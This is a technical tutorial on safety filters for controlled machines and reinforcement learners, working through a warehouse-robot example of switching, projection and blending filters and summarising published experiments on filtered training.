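Suppose the warehouse robot's task policy always accelerates towards the wall. Under the state-based takeover rule, the filter brakes when V reaches the threshold. Braking raises V, so the task policy regains control at the next reading and accelerates again. With 100 readings a second, the motors reverse about 25 times a second until the robot stops. The robot never hits the wall, but the switching wastes energy and wears out the hardware.

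### Why the filter keeps switching

The calculations below measure distance from an imaginary wall ε closer than the real one, so that the filter takes over at V = 0. At closing speed w, V changes at the rate

V̇ = −w − (2w/3)(u + d).

On level ground, where d = 0, V falls at 7w/3 under full acceleration and rises at w/3 under full braking. Because V falls seven times as fast as it rises, it can stay near zero only if the filter overrides the task policy and brakes 87.5 per cent of the time.

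If a slope slows the robot by 0.5 m/s², V falls at 2w and rises at 2w/3, and the share drops to 75 per cent. Under the worst disturbance, full braking only keeps V constant. The task policy never regains control, so the share is 100 per cent and there is no chattering at all. In general, with a disturbance bound D and an actual disturbance d, the share is

1 − (D − d)/4.

Chattering depends on the gap between the disturbance the filter allows for and the one the robot encounters. Real disturbances are usually milder than the bound, and a more cautious bound widens the gap. With a bound of 1.5 m/s² on level ground, the filter would override the task policy 62.5 per cent of the time, and the task and safety policies would alternate more evenly.

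How often the filter intervenes also depends on the task policy. If the policy only coasted, the filter with the original bound would override it 75 per cent of the time on level ground. If the policy braked at 1.5 m/s² or more, V would not fall and the filter would not act.

Reading the state more often makes the switching faster without changing these shares. In the limit of continuous readings, the switching becomes infinitely fast and the state moves along the boundary, which control engineers call a sliding mode. The robot then moves as if it received the average of the two commands. On level ground, this average is one-eighth of +2 and seven-eighths of −2, or −1.5 m/s². With the helpful slope, it is −1 m/s², and the slope supplies the other −0.5 m/s². The robot slows at 1.5 m/s² in both cases, the same rate as under full braking and the worst disturbance. Some controllers create a sliding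 mode on purpose because the resulting motion doesn't depend on the disturbance, but in a safety filter it is a by-product.

### What the switching costs

Each switch is as large as the hardware allows, because the fallback policy for a machine like this one is bang-bang, meaning that it always drives the motors to a limit. On level ground, steady braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop the robot in the same distance. The average square of the command, a common stand-in for energy use, is 78 per cent higher with switching than with steady braking (4 against 2.25).

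Chattering wastes some of the motors' effort. As the robot slows from 3 m/s to a stop over 3 m, the motors push it towards the wall for one-eighth of the distance, which adds 0.75 joules per kilogram. The brakes then have to absorb 5.25 joules per kilogram instead of 4.5. Each reversal also jolts the gears and any load the robot is carrying.

Slow actuators make the reversals less frequent, but the robot departs further from a smooth path. If a command takes 0.05 seconds to act, the task policy's acceleration continues for that long after the filter commands braking, and at 3 m/s, V drops by a further 0.35 m. Akametalu and colleagues noted that switching can also stall a system, when the two policies cancel each other out and the machine makes no progress on its task.

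### Waiting longer before handing back control

Hysteresis makes the filter switch less often. Suppose the fallback policy keeps control until V reaches a release level of 0.3 m, and the robot arrives at the boundary at 3 m/s on level ground. The filter brakes for 0.34 seconds, which slows the robot to 2.3 m/s and raises V to 0.3 m. The task policy then accelerates the robot for 0.05 seconds before V returns to zero. Control switches between the two policies five times before the robot stops, compared with about fifty times without hysteresis at 100 readings a second.

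Hysteresis doesn't affect the guarantee, because the filter still takes over at the same level. But each switch is still a full reversal, and the filter still brakes for about 86 per cent of each cycle. Hysteresis can also trap the robot. On its last approach the robot is moving at only 1.7 m/s, and braking to a standstill raises V by 0.24 m, which is not enough to reach the release level. The task policy can't regain control unless the fallback policy backs the robot away from the wall.

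A minimum dwell time makes the fallback policy keep control for a fixed period after each takeover. A dwell time of 0.3 seconds limits the robot to about three takeovers a second, even if noise in the state estimate makes the computed V repeatedly cross the threshold. The filter must still check V when the period ends, because under the worst disturbance V will not have risen. The designer can safely give the task policy a minimum dwell time too only if the takeover threshold leaves enough margin for anything the task policy might do during that time.

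### Projecting onto the safe actions

Hysteresis and dwell times don't make the fallback action less harsh. A projection filter is meant to soften it by choosing, at the boundary, the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that keep V from falling under the worst disturbance. Borquez and colleagues call this the smooth least-restrictive filter. If the dynamics are linear in the control, a quadratic program finds the action quickly.

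Projection does not change the warehouse robot's chattering. Under the worst disturbance, V̇ = −(2w/3)(u + 2), which is nonnegative only if u ≤ −2. The motors can't brake harder than 2 m/s², so full braking is the only safe action.

The same happens in any machine with a single control input that affects V, provided that its closest approach to failure is still ahead. V is then less than the margin l, and the steady equation from the safety game makes the best achievable rate of V exactly zero. Only actions that achieve this rate are safe, and with a single input there is just one. With several inputs, each with its own limits and each affecting V, the only safe action is still the fallback policy's, which sets each actuator to one of its limits.

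Projection does help when an actuator has no effect on V. If the robot also had a lift for shelves, a projection filter would take over the wheels and leave the lift to the task policy, whereas a filter that switches policies would take over both.

### Limiting how fast V may fall

A blending filter, such as Kim and Kim's, starts earlier. It picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

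min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) ≥ −γV,

where γ is a rate per second, which Kim and Kim call α, and not the discount factor of reinforcement learning. Some action always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, because the fallback policy keeps V from falling at all.

For the robot, the condition becomes

u ≤ 3γV/(2w) − 2.

With γ = 4 at 3 m/s, the right-hand side is 2V − 2. It permits full acceleration as long as V is at least 2 m, so the filter starts to act 2 m from the boundary. As V falls further, the filter reduces the acceleration and then applies the brakes. On level ground, while the filter is acting, V changes at the rate w/3 − γV, so it settles at w/(3γ), or 0.25 m. There the command is −1.5 m/s², the same as the average command in the sliding mode, but steady. The command goes from full acceleration to nearly this rate of braking in less than a second and does not reverse along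 the way.

The filter brakes only as hard as the disturbance requires, without measuring it. If a slope slows the robot by 0.5 m/s², V settles at 0.5 m and the filter brakes at only 1 m/s². Under the worst disturbance, V keeps shrinking towards zero and the braking approaches full force.

This smoothness gives the task policy less freedom. At 3 m/s, the filter intervenes 5 m from the wall, although the robot could still stop in time if it began braking 3 m away. A larger γ delays the intervention, as the following table shows for this speed on level ground.

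| γ (per second) | Distance from the boundary where the filter starts to act | Distance where V settles | Longest interval between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 1 m | 1 s |
| 4 | 2 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 s |
| 20 | 0.4 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 s |
| 100 | 0.08 m | 0.01 m | 0.01 s |

The last column is 1/γ, which should be no shorter than the time Δ between readings. A digital filter holds each command until the next reading, and over that interval V's offset from its settling point is multiplied by roughly 1 − γΔ. If γΔ is greater than 1, this factor is negative, so V overshoots the settling point and the command swings back and forth. If γΔ is greater than 2, the swings grow until the motors hit their limits, and the chattering returns. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the robot's γ should therefore be no more than about 10.

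The same limit protects the robot between readings. If V can fall at a rate of at most γV and γΔ is less than 1, V cannot reach zero in one step, apart from small corrections for the change in speed. The filter still needs a takeover threshold ε to handle actuation delays and errors in V. The designer can include it by replacing V with V − ε on the right-hand side of the condition.

### Comparisons on three machines

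Borquez and colleagues compared switching, projection and blending on a simulated rocket, a simulated blimp and a Turtlebot4. Without a filter, the planner that proposed the rocket's controls missed the landing pad, and the planners for the blimp and Turtlebot4 ignored obstacles.

The rocket had one second to reach the pad, so its filters had to keep it in states from which it could still do so. The fallback policy alone used a lot of energy but caused little jerk (abrupt change in the control signal) because the thrust seldom changed from one limit to the other. The switching filter chattered and caused much more jerk, so the jerk came mainly from alternating between policies rather than from the full-force actions. Projection and blending both reduced the jerk. Blending also had the lowest total cost, a measure that combines thrust with distance from the pad, followed by projection and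 then switching.

With the blending filter's γ set to 0.05, the rocket flew almost as it did under the fallback policy, and the cost was high. The cost fell as γ rose to about 1, then rose slowly at higher values because the filter let the rocket get close to the boundary and then had to make corrections that added to the cost. At γ = 50 the filter behaved much like projection.

For the blimp, switching again used the most energy and caused the most jerk of the three filters, and projection reduced both. Only blending kept the blimp clear of the obstacles for the whole flight. At γ = 4 the blimp passed fairly close to them, while at γ = 0.75 the filter kept pushing it away, so it took a winding, inefficient route to its goal. Borquez and colleagues also tested a filter based on a control barrier function they derived from the distance to the obstacles. It performed much like blending with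 γ = 4, but slightly worse because it ruled out more states.

The Turtlebot4 could turn at up to 0.75 radians per second, and the switching filter made it turn at that limit whenever it came too close to an obstacle. Projection reduced energy, jerk and cost, even though the robot's turn rate was the only input. With the exact solution of the game, projection would have had only one turn rate available at most of these takeovers. The improvement may partly come from errors in the computed V, which can leave the filter more room. Blending with γ = 2 kept the robot further from the obstacles. With γ = 0.5 the robot stayed further away still, but it used more energy and moved less smoothly.

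Smoother filters need more computing time. The switching filter only evaluates the fallback policy. Projection solves an optimisation problem whenever the state is at the boundary, and blending solves one at every step. On the Turtlebot4, the extra time was too short to matter.

Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high γ, which they say spares the designer most of the tuning. For the rocket, they rate projection a close second because it needs less computing time. A high γ suits their rocket simulation, where the time step Δ was half a millisecond, so γΔ was only 0.025 even at γ = 50. On a machine with slower readings, the designer has to keep γ below 1/Δ. The comparisons also cover only one task on each machine, so the rankings could change with a better planner. In Kim and Kim's tests, however, the learner also did better with blending than with a switching filter.

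### Building the rate into the value function

Blending filters borrow their condition from control barrier functions. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) built the rate at which the margin may shrink into the safety game itself. They observed that the optimal policy for V is too cautious to use all the time because it never lets the margin shrink, even when the machine is far from danger. The usual remedy is to switch to this policy only near the boundary, but this makes the motion jerky and sensitive to errors in the computed gradient.

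Their control barrier-value function is

B(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), of min e^{γ(τ − t)}·l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T.

It differs from the value function of the original game only in the exponential factor, which gives later margins more weight. A margin of 1 m now and a margin of 0.37 m after 1/γ seconds count the same, so the machine may approach an obstacle without lowering its score as long as it does so slowly enough. The factor is always positive, so it cannot turn a safe trajectory into an unsafe one, and B has the same sign as V everywhere. Choi and colleagues prove that B is the unique viscosity solution of

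min{ l(x) − B, ∂B/∂t + H(x, ∇B) + γB } = 0, with B(x, T) = l(x).

Setting γ to zero gives back the original equation. The filter picks, from the actions for which B falls no faster than γB under the worst disturbance, the one closest to the learning controller's proposal. Such an action exists wherever B has a gradient.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a point whose acceleration was limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 and whose velocity was subject to a disturbance of up to 0.2. A simple controller steered the point towards a target. With γ = 0 and γ = 0.2, the filter was too conservative for the point to reach the target, but with γ = 0.5 the point reached it. In a second simulation, a car moving at constant speed steered round an obstacle with a smoother control signal than under the switching filter.

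In a third simulation, the car had to pass obstacles and reach a goal within a set time. A filter based on B, which only had to keep the car safe for that time, let it through, but a filter that had to keep it safe forever did not. The time-limited filter is useful for a task with a known end, but a learner that trains for hours needs the version without a time limit.

In that version, B doesn't stop the warehouse robot from chattering. Where B equals l, B depends only on the distance to the wall, which the motors can't immediately affect, so the filter accepts any command. Where B is less than l, the equation makes the best achievable rate of change of B exactly −γB, so only the best action, full braking, satisfies the condition. With γ = 4 and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter changes from one case to the other about a millimetre from the boundary, which makes it almost identical to the switching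 filter.

Borquez and colleagues' blending filter avoids this because it uses the original V. The best achievable rate of V is zero and the filter accepts any rate above −γV, so it permits a range of actions. Designers can also change γ while the machine is running, whereas B must be recomputed for each γ. Dallas and colleagues avoided recomputing their learned version of B by giving the network γ as an additional input, so they could adjust γ during experiments with their racing car.

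Dallas and colleagues also made the control signal smoother by having their filter command how fast the steering angle and the torque change. The angle and the torque themselves become part of the state. Even if the command jumps from one limit to the other, the steering angle changes gradually. The method adds two state variables, and the filter has to intervene earlier because the steering angle takes time to change.

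### Kinks in V

A blending filter can still produce sudden jumps in the action where V has a kink, because its condition contains the gradient of V, which differs sharply on either side of the kink. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the solution of a quadratic program of this kind is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportional amount, but this bound fails at a kink in V.

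Borquez and colleagues simulated a car heading straight for an obstacle, where V has such a kink. The car got round the obstacle safely whether they used the slope of V to the left or to the right of the kink, though the two slopes sent it in opposite directions. Either slope is enough here because V is the larger of two margins, and the car only needs to secure one of them.

At the opposite kind of kink, V is the smaller of two margins, as when the car has to avoid both walls of a narrow corridor. The slope on each side describes only the nearer wall, so a filter that uses that slope alone might steer the car into the other wall. A careful designer would impose a condition for each wall. The fallback policy can also chatter here, even when no task policy opposes it, because it steers hard right on one side of the centre line and hard left on the other.

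A neural network with smooth activation functions has a gradient everywhere. Borquez and colleagues trained one with DeepReach for the car and the obstacle, and it had a single gradient at the point where the exact V has a kink. The network also classified slightly more states as unsafe than the grid solver did, so the filter remained safe. The error won't always be in the safe direction. Here the kink is a valley in V, and rounding off the bottom tends to raise V, which makes states look safer than they are. The designer therefore has to test the smoothed function like any other learned one.

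### A filter for human drivers

Abrupt takeovers are especially unpleasant when the task policy is a person. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, developed a human-centred safety filter for driving at the limit and compared it with a switching filter. It learns a state–action value Q, as in the earlier section on learning from experience, and applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

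Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x),

where κ is between 0 and 1. This is the blending condition for a controller that acts in steps. V may lose at most the fraction 1 − κ of its value per step, and at 30 decisions a second a κ of about 0.87 corresponds to γ = 4. The best action always satisfies the condition, because its Q-value is V itself. The filter needs no equations of motion, either in training or at run time.

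Oh and colleagues tested the filter on the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The network received 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, and trained for more than three weeks. Using a steering wheel and pedals, 83 volunteers drove against one other car. For ten minutes, 29 of them drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the switching filter and 25 with no help. The volunteers knew only that they might receive assistance. Both filters used the same learned Q, so differences between them came from how they intervened. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their inputs.

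The human-centred filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, against 19.7 per cent for the switching filter. But it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Jerk was also significantly lower. Drivers with the human-centred filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. Those with the switching filter felt less in control than they had in an earlier session without help.

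Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no accidents and left the track significantly less often than those without help, but the two filters did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that blending is safer than switching. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Oh and colleagues had trained the network with the other cars as part of the environment, not as opponents who might try to cause a crash, because guarding against such opponents would have made overtaking impossible. Lap times were no better with the filter. The drivers sat still, so they judged smoothness by what they saw and felt through the controls.

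### A small correction at every step

A robot hand with 16 joints has a similar problem, since a sudden fallback action can make it drop what it is holding. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters based on a learned V with a residual filter, a neural network that adds a correction to the task policy's action. It uses the residual filter on the real hand. The operator sets the weight of the correction, and a higher weight makes the hand more cautious. The idea for the residual filter comes from ResSafe, an earlier method for humanoid robots.

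The hand had to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into a series of positions while the researchers held its wrist at various angles. The tests covered 4,800 target positions and took 13.3 hours. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of targets reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. When the hand relied on a single camera at the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. These figures measure safety and performance but not smoothness. The method has no guarantee because, unlike with the blending condition, nothing in a learned correction forces the action to become safe as V approaches zero.

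The hand's controller also smooths the commands. It averages each action with earlier ones and limits the change in each joint's target angle to 0.09 radians per step, at 20 steps a second. Many robots have this kind of smoothing, which may reduce chattering but also delays the safe action. The filter's model therefore has to include the smoothing, like any other actuation delay.

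## Training a policy under the filter

A task policy that always accelerates towards the wall triggers the filter on every approach. A policy that is still learning can change its behaviour, but only if its training data show that unsafe proposals gain nothing. In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues warned that a learner that does not account for the filter may keep pushing at the boundary and converge very slowly, especially if it uses an on-policy method. These methods assume that the current policy chose the actions they learn from, which is false whenever the filter overrides it.

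Their remedy was to put the safety value function into the learner's objective. Their learner minimises a cost C(x, u), to which they added a barrier term:

C_S(x, u) = C(x, u) − c·log(V(x) − V_L),

where V_L is the level at which the filter takes over and c sets the weight of the term. Deep inside the safe set the term hardly varies, but it grows without limit as V approaches V_L. The learner can compute its slope from the gradient of V, which the solution of the safety game already provides, so the cost steers the policy away before the filter has to act.

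Akametalu and colleagues tested the barrier term on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole and balance it 25 cm from the middle of a one-metre track. In 100 seconds of learning, the policy with the term learned the task sooner than the one without it, and the filter intervened less. They report only one run of each, so the evidence is weak.

The barrier also changes the optimal behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot should come to rest against the wall, and its cost is p²/2. At rest V equals p, so with V_L = 0 the total cost, including the barrier, is lowest when the robot rests √c metres from the wall. With c = 0.002, the weight in the cart simulation, the robot stops 4.5 cm short of the wall. With c = 0.2 it stops 45 cm short, and more training does not bring it closer.

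### What overriding does to the training data

Suppose the robot is moving at 3 m/s with V = 0.40 m, and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The filter checks the proposed action, so it permits coasting and any braking but no acceleration. If it replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one, every proposal to accelerate becomes coasting. Proposals to accelerate at 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² then produce the same motion and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

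Aliasing removes information the learner needs. If the robot carries a load that sudden braking would tip over, braking gently now would yield more reward than coasting. Many learners improve a policy by following the slope of a task critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each action. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the slope there is zero, because a slightly smaller proposal has the same result. Random exploration may still find the better action, but if its standard deviation is 0.5 m/s², only about one proposal in 740 falls within the permitted range.

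With several controls, projection onto the permitted actions loses only part of the information. Markgraf and colleagues show that the lost part is the direction perpendicular to the edge of the permitted set. If the robot also has a lift that doesn't affect V, it can keep learning to use the lift while the filter corrects its wheels. A filter that replaces the whole action with the fallback would interrupt that learning too.

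Overriding also changes how often the learner experiences each action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that projection over-explores the edge of the permitted set because it moves every unsafe proposal there. If the policy's proposals are spread evenly around the limit, half of the executed actions are exactly at the limit. The visited states also cluster. Under the switching filter on level ground, a robot that always proposes accelerating follows the edge of the safe set to the wall, and seven out of eight transitions it records along the edge show full braking.

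A policy trained under the filter gets no data from outside the safe set. This usually speeds up learning, since the learner wastes no time on crashes, though Krasowski and colleagues note that unfiltered learners may sometimes learn more about the dynamics from unsafe actions. It also leaves the policy untrained outside the safe set, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

### Storing the proposed or the executed action

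When the filter overrides an action, the learner can store either the proposed action or the executed one in the transition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic assigns outcomes to actions that never took place. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) say in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy methods must store the proposed action.

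Storing the proposed action is valid if the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. Near the wall, the command "accelerate" then makes the robot coast, and the critic learns the true result of giving that command. The data remain correct as long as the filter does not change.

There is a further reason to store the proposal when using on-policy methods. The policy often draws its actions from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and training moves μ towards actions that turned out well. An action u affects μ in proportion to (u − μ)/σ². With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, this factor has a magnitude of 2 for an action one standard deviation from the centre. If the filter substitutes full braking and the learner stores −2 as its own action, the magnitude is 14. The update then depends mainly on an action the policy would practically never have chosen. If the filter projects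 the proposal onto coasting, the magnitude is only 6.

This fits experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, in which storing the executed action helped when the filter projected unsafe proposals onto the nearest permitted action, but hurt when it replaced them with an unrelated safe action. The harm was most visible with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method.

Off-policy methods can learn from either the proposed action or the executed one. Storing the executed action gives them an accurate record of the machine's dynamics, which stays valid if the filter later changes. However, the critic then has no data on unsafe actions and has to extrapolate. If coasting earns more reward than braking, the critic may rate full acceleration higher still, and the policy keeps proposing it. The error can also spread to earlier states, because their targets include the critic's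 estimate for the policy's next action. Passing that action through the filter before the critic evaluates it would prevent this spread.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods. They also tested storing both after each override, which helped with projection but not with replacement.

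### Penalising interventions

A penalty gives the learner back a slope where aliasing has made the reward flat. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract the squared size of the correction from the reward:

r′ = r − k·‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²,

where k is the weight. If the robot proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s² and the filter makes it coast, a weight of 1 costs it 2.25 units of reward. Reducing the proposal reduces the penalty, so the policy moves towards the permitted range. Once it is near the limit, ordinary exploration often reaches permitted actions and can discover that gentle braking earns more.

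Unlike the barrier term, this penalty need not change the best behaviour, because a policy can avoid it entirely by proposing the action the filter would have executed. But a policy that draws its actions at random still incurs the penalty whenever a draw crosses the limit, so a heavy penalty may keep it further from the limit than necessary.

Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty for every intervention improved training in their experiments. They warn that a penalty may fail in other environments because the learner may find an unintended way to collect reward. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none.

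The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that training can differentiate through the projection from proposed to executed action. For a single control beyond its limit, however, the derivative of the projection is exactly zero. When the filter belongs to the environment, a neural critic only approximates this flat region, so some useful slope may remain. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value functions under mild assumptions. In their tests, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties that arrangement matched or outperformed the improved version of the other across a range of environments.

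Leaving the filter in the environment is simpler because the learning algorithm needs no changes. Krasowski and colleagues report that an earlier analysis argued policy-gradient methods need the projection in their gradient to learn stably, but they considered it unclear whether this was necessary in practice. Markgraf and colleagues' results suggest that a well-chosen penalty matters more than where the filter is placed.

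### Replacing or projecting unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and action masking, in which the learner can choose only from actions already verified as safe. In their main test, a simulated quadrotor with six state variables had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered learners still had some after training had converged.

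Replacement earned the highest reward on average and needed the fewest interventions. In the main comparison, it substituted a random safe action, which gives the learner data from the whole permitted range, not just its edge. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. With a penalty for interventions, both replacement and projection beat the average of the unfiltered learners.

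The task probably favoured replacement. The hovering point lies well inside the safe set, so a trained quadrotor has little reason to go near the edge, and a random action has little long-term effect on its performance. Kim and Kim found that their learner did better with blending than with switching, and concluded that switching is unsuitable for unstable systems like their two-link pendulum. But their task conflicted more with safety, because it rewarded the learner for moving the pendulum's base far from the centre or for moving it fast. The size of each correction matters more when the rewards lie near the edge of the safe set.

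### When filtered training loses nothing

These remedies treat the filter as an obstacle to learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce long-run performance. They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted reward using only policies that never enter the failure set, not even with a small probability.

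Let Ω be the largest possible safe set. An action is safe at a state x in Ω if every next state that can occur lies in Ω too. A perfect filter φ turns a proposal u into an executed action φ(x, u) and meets two conditions:

- φ(x, u) is safe for every proposal u;
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the world as the learner experiences it. The learner may propose any action, but the reward and the next state follow from φ(x, u). The theorem makes three claims about this process, assuming that every training run starts in Ω:

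1. **Safe learning.** The machine stays in Ω throughout training, whatever policies the learner tries.
2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy comes within δ of the best possible return in the filtered process, the same policy combined with the same filter comes within δ of the best safe policy in the original process.

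Learning is safe by induction, because the machine starts in Ω and no executed action can take it out. Convergence follows because the filter is a fixed rule, so the filtered process is itself a decision process with fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards. The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of its environment.

For optimality, let W(x) be the best expected total reward from state x, let γ be the discount factor, and let E[W(x′)] be the average of W over the next states. Then

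max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ·E[W(x′)] } = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ·E[W(x′)] },

where x′ on the left follows the executed action φ(x, u). The two sides are equal because the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions. As with the discounted safety value, each side defines an update with only one solution, so the two solutions coincide. Finally, a policy earns the same in the filtered process as the policy and filter together earn in the original, because the machine executes the same actions in both.

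When V = 0.40 m at 3 m/s, the robot's learner can propose any acceleration from −2 to +2 m/s², but the filter only executes those from −2 to 0. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over the permitted actions. Whether an unsafe proposal leads to coasting or full braking doesn't change that best result, since the learner could have proposed either directly. So replacement and projection have the same best achievable return if they accept the same actions, and the differences in the experiments come from how well and how quickly the learners learned to achieve it.

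### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not bound how long learning takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. A tabular learner that tries every action often enough will eventually discover gentle braking in the earlier example, but one that follows the gradient of a neural critic may stay on the flat region for a very long time. Learners of the second kind generally have no convergence guarantee that the theorem could extend to the filtered setting. When an algorithm does have a guarantee, the filtered process must still provide enough exploration for it to hold.

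A policy trained under a filter must be deployed with the same filter. The robot may learn to propose full acceleration near the wall because a projection filter turns that proposal into the exact amount of braking or coasting the task requires. This policy is optimal in the filtered process, but removing the filter makes the robot crash, and replacing it with one that brakes at full force after every unsafe proposal makes the robot perform badly.

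Unlike a perfect filter, a real one usually has a margin, set by a takeover threshold, to absorb delays and errors, so it blocks some safe actions. If the filter leaves every action it accepts unchanged, the reasoning behind the theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that the learner can approach the best return among the policies the filter permits. But more training cannot recover behavior that the margin forbids, such as loading a shelf against the wall.

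The basic switching rule is not perfect in this sense either, because it ignores the proposed action and so overrides some safe actions near the edge of the safe set, such as coasting. A filter also blocks safe actions if its disturbance bound is too wide, and the claim of safe learning fails if the bound is too narrow.

The filter must also remain a fixed function of the state. With hysteresis, the filter's choice depends on whether it has already taken over, so the state given to the learner must include that fact. Revising the disturbance bound during training changes the decision process, and stored transitions that contain proposed actions then reflect the old filter.

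### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a walled square (the Goal task) or drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a wall (the Circle task). Touching a pillar or crossing a wall counted as a violation. The policy received 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle.

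The task policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, under two filters that shared a learned fallback policy. One filter compared the learned safety value with a threshold. The other checked a rollout of up to 100 steps, which had to end with the car almost at rest. The baselines were SAC without a filter, with each episode ending at a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected total cost of violations but doesn't forbid them. Each method was run five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

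With the rollout check, the car committed no violations in any run of either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in its network, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Unfiltered SAC had the most violations in the Circle task and CPO the most in the Goal task.

The filters did not reduce the final return. In the Goal task, both filtered policies matched SAC or did slightly better, while CPO was far behind after the same number of steps and caught up only with much longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout check learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return than the others. For this task, Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an unfiltered car into the wall repeatedly, so preventing those crashes leaves more useful data. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter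 saves less time.

These results are stronger evidence for filtered training than for the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, because the value-based one made mistakes and the rollout check can reject a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps. If unfiltered SAC had found the best safe policy for the Circle task, no filtered policy that respects the same constraints could have beaten it. The filtered policy's advantage must therefore come from better learning within the training budget, which the theorem does not address.

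The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback policy and safety value for two million steps, twenty times the budget of the Goal task, without a finished filter. They tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. CPO also had a smaller network than SAC, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, which weakens the comparison between them.

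### Training with the filter or adding it later

A designer could train the policy in a simulator without the filter and add the filter for deployment. On level ground, the warehouse robot's policy can then learn to start braking from 3 m/s only 2.25 m from the wall. A filter that allows for slopes intervenes at 3 m, so it overrides this policy on every fast approach. A policy trained with the filter can learn to brake steadily at 1.5 m/s² from just over 3.1 m. On level ground, this braking never triggers an intervention by a filter that checks proposed actions.

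Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They used a predictive safety filter, which plans a short safe continuation at each step. During training, they filtered the actions, penalised corrections, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. They argue that these changes apply to any safety filter. Restricting the starting states can save a lot of time. If the warehouse robot started at a random distance of up to 5 m and a random speed of up to 3 m/s, a fifth of its episodes would begin in states where the worst disturbance could force a crash.

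The table shows results for PPO policies, averaged over five training runs. The highest possible return is 250, and the rate of change measures how abruptly the commands vary in tests with the filter.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% | 4.7 |
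| Filter, correction weight k = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% | 9.4 |
| Filter, k = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% | 7.5 |
| Filter, k = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| Filter, k = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% | 3.0 |

Adding a filter to a policy trained without one lowered its return, as expected from the warehouse example. Some violations remained in filtered training because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints so that the filter's optimisation problem always had a solution. In the final tests with the filter, no policy violated a constraint.

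Filtering raised the final return only slightly above that of an unfiltered learner with a well-chosen violation penalty (214 against 210, with standard deviations of about 14). The filtered policy with k = 1 also changed its commands more abruptly than that learner did. The main benefits of filtered training are that it prevents violations and needs less data. Filtering and safe starts together let the learner pass a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute when all three measures were in use. Unfiltered training may therefore finish sooner in a fast simulator, but on a real machine the number of flights matters more than computing time.

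A policy can become very dependent on the filter, as the column without the filter shows. With k = 0.1, the return fell from 213 to 11 when the researchers switched the filter off, because the policy had little incentive to propose safe actions itself. With k = 10, the average return stayed the same, but all the policies violated constraints without the filter, so the penalty did not make the filter redundant.

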